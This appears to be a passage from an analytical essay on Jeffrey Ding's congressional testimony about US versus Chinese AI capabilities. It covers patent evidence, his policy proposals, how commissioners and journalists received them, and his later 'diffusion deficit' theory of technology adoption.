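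Senator Talent asked whether Kania and Ding disagreed, since Kania had described a Chinese military that was moving quickly and Ding had described the United States as ahead of everyone else. Kania thought the two views were compatible. She studied military research and the capacity to adopt new technology, and said this work was "quite a bit more opaque" than civilian research and so less visible in patents and publications, especially in China.

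Ding agreed that there was no necessary conflict and deferred to her on the Chinese military. He said he had wanted a hard measure that he could apply to both countries, since anyone can list achievements and ambitions on either side. He granted that many of the most important weapons systems go unpatented. Drawing on Schmid, he argued that arms makers do patent the components, so a patent count still reflects the strength behind the secret systems. He added that American forces had experience using drones in the field and data from that use.

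The defence works only if the two countries are equally willing to patent components. Konaev and Abdulla give reasons to doubt this kind of assumption, because a patent requires disclosure, which can help an enemy, and countries weigh that risk differently. They cite a Russian arms executive who complained that Russia's defence companies register no patents abroad, while firms such as Raytheon hold thousands. Military-civil fusion also complicates the comparison, because if a Chinese army unit uses software from a commercial company, the patent may well be classed as civilian and left out of the count.

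Toner tried to reconcile the two witnesses by saying that Ding had studied current capabilities and Kania had studied intentions, and that the indicators so far suggested little Chinese success. Kania did not accept this and said that results were beginning to appear, citing hypersonic weapons and the use of machine learning to interpret images from satellites and other sensors. Only the second example is evidence about AI, and a search for "unmanned" would miss that sort of work. The witnesses did disagree about how far China had already got, and Ding's patent count could not resolve the disagreement.

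### Testing the raw counts

Ding applied none of his corrections for patent quality to facial recognition or military technology.

Removing 20 per cent inflation from China's 900 facial recognition patents would have left 750, still five times the American number. Ding's preferred test, which counts only inventions also filed abroad, might have shown no Chinese lead in this field, China's clearest strength. If facial recognition followed the pattern for AI in general, Chinese applicants would have filed 4 per cent of their 900 inventions abroad, or 36, and American applicants 32 per cent of at most 150, or up to 48.

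Ding did not apply the same corrections to military patents, where they would have reduced China's total and widened the American lead. It is therefore hard to accuse him of simply choosing whichever count suited the United States. Foreign filing is a poor test for weapons, which governments often do not want described abroad, but Ding could have compared citations. Schmid's article had found that later patents cite military inventions about as often as comparable civilian ones, so there was no obvious reason to consider citations a worse guide to quality in this field than in the rest of AI.

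## What Ding advised and how he was received

Ding advised Congress that if the United States was ahead in AI and likely to stay there, it had time to think before acting, and keeping the status quo was a defensible choice. He warned that government attempts to steer a technology industry often backfire. He then proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, helping promising ideas reach the market, and paying more attention to AI accidents.

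### The three proposals

Ding wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to address the AI abstraction problem. The OTA had advised Congress on scientific questions from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. An office with technical staff might have caught the House subcommittee's mistake about research spending. Commissioner Thea Lee told the witnesses that funding the OTA was really important and that the United States needed to do it regardless of what China did.

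Ding's second proposal was to help promising ideas cross the "Valley of Death", the gap between an idea and a large-scale commercial product. He offered this as an alternative to policies that focus on blocking Chinese investment. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing record, Commissioner Andreas Borgeas asks how the United States could better connect its commercial, military and civic research, and Ding gives two examples. One was a Defense Department loan programme, modelled on the Energy Department's, that would work with startup accelerators to fund risky young companies. Ding credited this idea to Joshua Israel. The other was a consortium of companies, universities and hospitals that would share research and data analysis on brain disorders.

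This proposal fits his assessment, because a country strong in research and shared software can most easily waste that strength by failing to turn it into products. But a government loan programme is a form of industrial policy, which he warned often backfires.

Third, Ding asked Congress to worry less about supremacy over China and more about accidents and loss of control. He drew on Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who had argued that armed forces racing for better technology may lose control of what they build. A country with a comfortable lead has less excuse to cut corners on safety. But accidents would also harm a country that was behind, so this proposal depends less than his others on his view of who was ahead.

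### What became of them

In September 2023, Ding was still asking Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress relied instead on its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, which had set up a technology assessment team a few months before the 2019 hearing.

The loan programme has come closest to being adopted, though nothing suggests that Ding's testimony was the cause. The Defense Department created an Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022, and a year later Congress gave it the power to lend. Its first loan, in 2025, was $150 million to MP Materials, a publicly traded rare-earths producer. This is very different from backing risky AI startups, though it may be a sensible use of the money.

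The record on accidents is mixed. The Commerce Department opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023, then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement addresses a risk close to those that concerned Danzig, but it covers only one decision.

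The US government departed from the status quo in 2022, when Congress voted about $52 billion to support the semiconductor industry and the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ding's later evidence makes the restrictions look more reasonable than his general advice would suggest. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he and a co-author, Jenny Xiao, had found 17 Chinese language models built with chips from the American company Nvidia and only three built with Chinese chips. He listed chip supply among the things that slowed Chinese developers. If China depended so heavily on one American product, restricting it was a serious option. But Ding also pointed out that Chinese researchers could still legally rent the same chips from Amazon or Microsoft, which shows how easily such a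 policy can fail.

### Kamphausen's challenge

Commissioner Roy Kamphausen said he wanted to be reassured, but he asked whether Ding was engaged in special pleading for the United States or the West when he looked past the raw numbers to the quality of patents. He also asked what Chinese scholars would say in reply.

Ding answered only the second question. He said that he translated Chinese texts for much of his work, that many of them described China as behind, and that Chinese analysts tended to play down their country's advantages. This shows that he had not invented the gap, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because some of the agreement was circular. For example, Tan Tieniu gave China's legislators an estimate that was evidently Ding's own.

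Ding then gave two arguments against his own position. The first was his point about chips, that a new technology can help countries catch up if they were behind in the old one. He also said that analysts, himself included, might pay too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology into general use. America could remain the leading inventor while some of its inventions spread faster in China. Kai-Fu Lee had made much the same case in *AI Superpowers*, and it was the most serious objection Ding faced that day.

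Ding gave three reasons for still favouring the United States. Americans would take care to prevent accidents, which would preserve public trust and allow AI to spread sustainably. They would build bridges across the Valley of Death. And they would benefit from clusters of companies and skilled people in places such as Silicon Valley. The clusters already existed, but the first two reasons were predictions that the country would do what he was urging it to do, so his optimism depended partly on Congress or American companies taking his advice.

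### Sputnik and the opposite mistake

Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked whether anyone had studied what the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Some American commentators were calling China's progress in AI a new Sputnik moment. Ding replied that the United States might have overestimated its rival in the case of Sputnik. Citing the historian Walter McDougall, he said that some believed the United States could have launched a satellite first, and that its system of innovation proved stronger over time. He added that the American response may have raised the risk of miscalculation and war.

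Yet he also credited that response with creating the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later became DARPA. He counted DARPA's bets on AI among America's advantages. A scare based on a mistaken estimate had produced an institution he admired, which complicates the lesson that Americans should stay calm, though exaggeration can still do harm.

Ding thought one part of the post-Sputnik approach no longer applied. The government had funded military inventions and let them "spin off" into civilian products. Because companies now led in much of the technology, he recommended the reverse, which he called "spin-on," with the armed forces drawing on what companies make.

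Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler said that the American government had not been good at judging Chinese capabilities or how long China needed to achieve anything, and that it had been wrong about how rapidly China could modernise its military. Ding did not reply. Washington had evidently overestimated the Soviet Union and underestimated China. Neither precedent shows which error it was making about AI, so together they support Ding's OTA proposal more than his verdict on China's capabilities.

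The second problem Fiedler raised was asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker side exploits particular vulnerabilities of a stronger one. He expected AI to help adversaries wage it well before they could match American forces conventionally. If he was right, China could do serious damage with AI without overtaking the United States in anything Ding measured.

### The Commission's report and the press

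The Commission gave more weight to the threat. According to TechNode (2019), the Commission found in its annual report that November that Chinese companies and research institutes were "advancing uses of AI that could undermine US economic leadership" and give China an asymmetrical advantage in warfare. The finding about warfare resembles Fiedler's concern, which Thea Lee had also raised in her opening statement.

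The assessment that TechNode describes nonetheless has much in common with Ding's. In it, China has less AI talent than the United States, which was one of his main findings, and is behind in chips, which he had discussed only under questioning. China is also applying AI quickly, a point Ding had raised as a counterargument to his own view. The Commission could accept nearly all of his facts about the present and still be more worried than he was, because a country can threaten another's economic leadership long before it is ready to overtake it.

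Journalists mostly quoted Ding as a skeptic of China's AI strength. Three days after the hearing, Air Force Times (2019) ran a report by C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, that presented the hearing as an inquiry into how China's armed forces might exploit civilian technology. The report accurately quoted Ding's written statement that China "has been hyped as an AI superpower", but Ding had deferred to Elsa Kania on the report's main subject.

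A month later, Fortune published *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), which contrasted Ding's view with the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world. The article reported his view that China's prowess was exaggerated and presented it as a counterpoint to talk of a Cold War-style AI arms race. This is a fair summary of his thesis, but a reader could take "exaggerated" to mean "weak", and Ding had ranked China second in the world in people able to apply AI.

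CSET's summary was less reliable. Its mistake about business applications matters more in hindsight because Ding later based his academic work on the claim that Chinese businesses adopt new technology slowly.

### From invention to diffusion

Ding had already made part of that later argument in 2019. When Thea Lee asked how to recognise a turning point, he said that the steam engine took 80 years to have its full effect and that electricity took perhaps 40 to come into wide use. He classed AI with both as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that almost any industry can use.

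By February 2023 Ding was an assistant professor at George Washington University, and he returned to the Commission with a fuller theory. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, distinguished a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions through its economy. The two usually go together, because the inventor has a head start. But he cited an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, which implies that a country can grow by adopting other people's inventions. A country can also invent a great deal and adopt little. Ding called this a "diffusion deficit", and argued that a country with one is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions would suggest. He gave the Soviet Union as a historical example and China as a current one.

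Ding told the commissioners that their 2022 report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. The count illustrates his point but proves little, since a writer can discuss diffusion under other names, such as commercialisation or adoption. The Commission had evidently paid attention in 2019 to how quickly China applied AI.

Ding made the argument for scholars in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), published in the Review of International Political Economy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) presented it to a general audience. Ding also published a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in 2024.

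In 2019 Ding objected that others ignored quality when they counted patents and papers. In 2023 he told the Commission that such indicators measure invention and can mislead even when accurate. Under his theory, the large American lead in AI experts matters less than he had implied in 2019, and the much smaller lead in practitioners matters more. He now wrote that broadening the pool of AI workers may be at least as important as producing the best experts.

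Ding had also come to agree with Kai-Fu Lee that implementation was crucial to deciding the contest, but he thought the United States was better at it than China.

He changed his advice accordingly, keeping his "keep calm" and OTA recommendations but replacing the other two with a call to invest in diffusion. He proposed supporting community colleges that train AI workers, and centres and field services that help small businesses adopt AI. He no longer listed accidents separately, though he told the senators that regulating AI at home would not let China race ahead.

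### How strong the evidence for a deficit is

Ding's main measure came from the Global Innovation Index for 2020, in which WIPO ranks countries on dozens of indicators. Ding sorted the relevant indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion. For instance, the quality of a country's top universities counted towards innovation, and the links between its universities and businesses counted towards diffusion. He then averaged each country's rankings in each group.

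| Country | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China is nearly level with the United States on innovation but 20 places behind on diffusion. The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so almost half of China's 33-place drop may reflect something about the indicators that affects both countries. The remaining 18 places are still a substantial difference, but they depend on which indicators Ding assigned to which group. The index also does not measure AI, and an average of rankings does not show how large the gaps between countries are.

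For technologies closer to AI, Ding gave the senators figures on cloud computing, which companies usually need to run AI. More than 85 per cent of American companies used it in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He also cited an international index of access to information technology that placed China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The cloud figure is better evidence because it covers businesses. The index, which dated from 2017, covers the whole population, so poor rural areas can lower China's ranking even if its factories are modern.

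Ding's evidence on education has a different weakness. He counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. The count gives some indication of where students can learn from active researchers, but it measures invention, and Ding was using it to assess diffusion. A college can train competent engineers without publishing at the top conferences, and by Ding's own theory those engineers are the people who spread a technology. His count of papers written jointly by university and company researchers is a better measure of diffusion. From 2015 to 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many of these papers as China.

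None of these figures measures how many businesses use AI. The South China Morning Post quoted Ding telling the senators that Chinese adoption rates for cloud computing, industrial software and related technologies "lag far behind the US". He was inferring the future of AI from how China had adopted similar technologies. That was reasonable in 2023, when few companies anywhere had much experience with language models, but better data could overturn the inference.

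Ding also made the bolder claim to the senators that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models, quoting an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. The best Chinese models are now months behind. His argument about diffusion does not depend on that outdated estimate, since a country can have excellent models that few of its businesses use.

### Replies, and the question of open models

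*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews of Ding's book, with a contribution from Ding. Daniel Drezner titled his review "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". It is fair to press Ding on politics, because governments can speed up or obstruct the spread of a technology, and Ding himself cites political limits on speech as one reason for the slow progress of China's language models.

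Ding also told both the Commission and the Senate committee that the theory concerned long-run economic growth, and that invention might rightly come first in judging military power or control over supply chains. Both were among the commissioners' chief worries in 2019, so a diffusion deficit would only partly reassure them. Ding noted, however, that armed forces can also be quick to field a new system but slow to adopt it throughout their ranks.

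The Chinese government has since made adoption an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan, with targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The public has taken to AI quickly. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population. Neither fact refutes Ding's claim, which is about businesses, above all small and medium-sized ones. The plan doesn't show that its targets will be met, and Ding had always granted that China does well with consumer products such as mobile payments.

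In Sinica's podcast interview with Ding, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked whether China's powerful technology companies and new enthusiasm for open source might be closing its deficit in technology diffusion. There is a good case that they might be. Ding had told the senators that China faced an "implementation gap" in making language models cheap enough for smaller businesses, and Chinese open-weight models are cheap enough to have won customers in the United States.

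A company that has never moved its records onto computers, or that cannot hire anyone to adapt a model, gains little from free access to China's open models. American companies can download the same models, and they may get more out of them than Chinese companies do if Ding is right that American companies are better at putting new technology to work.
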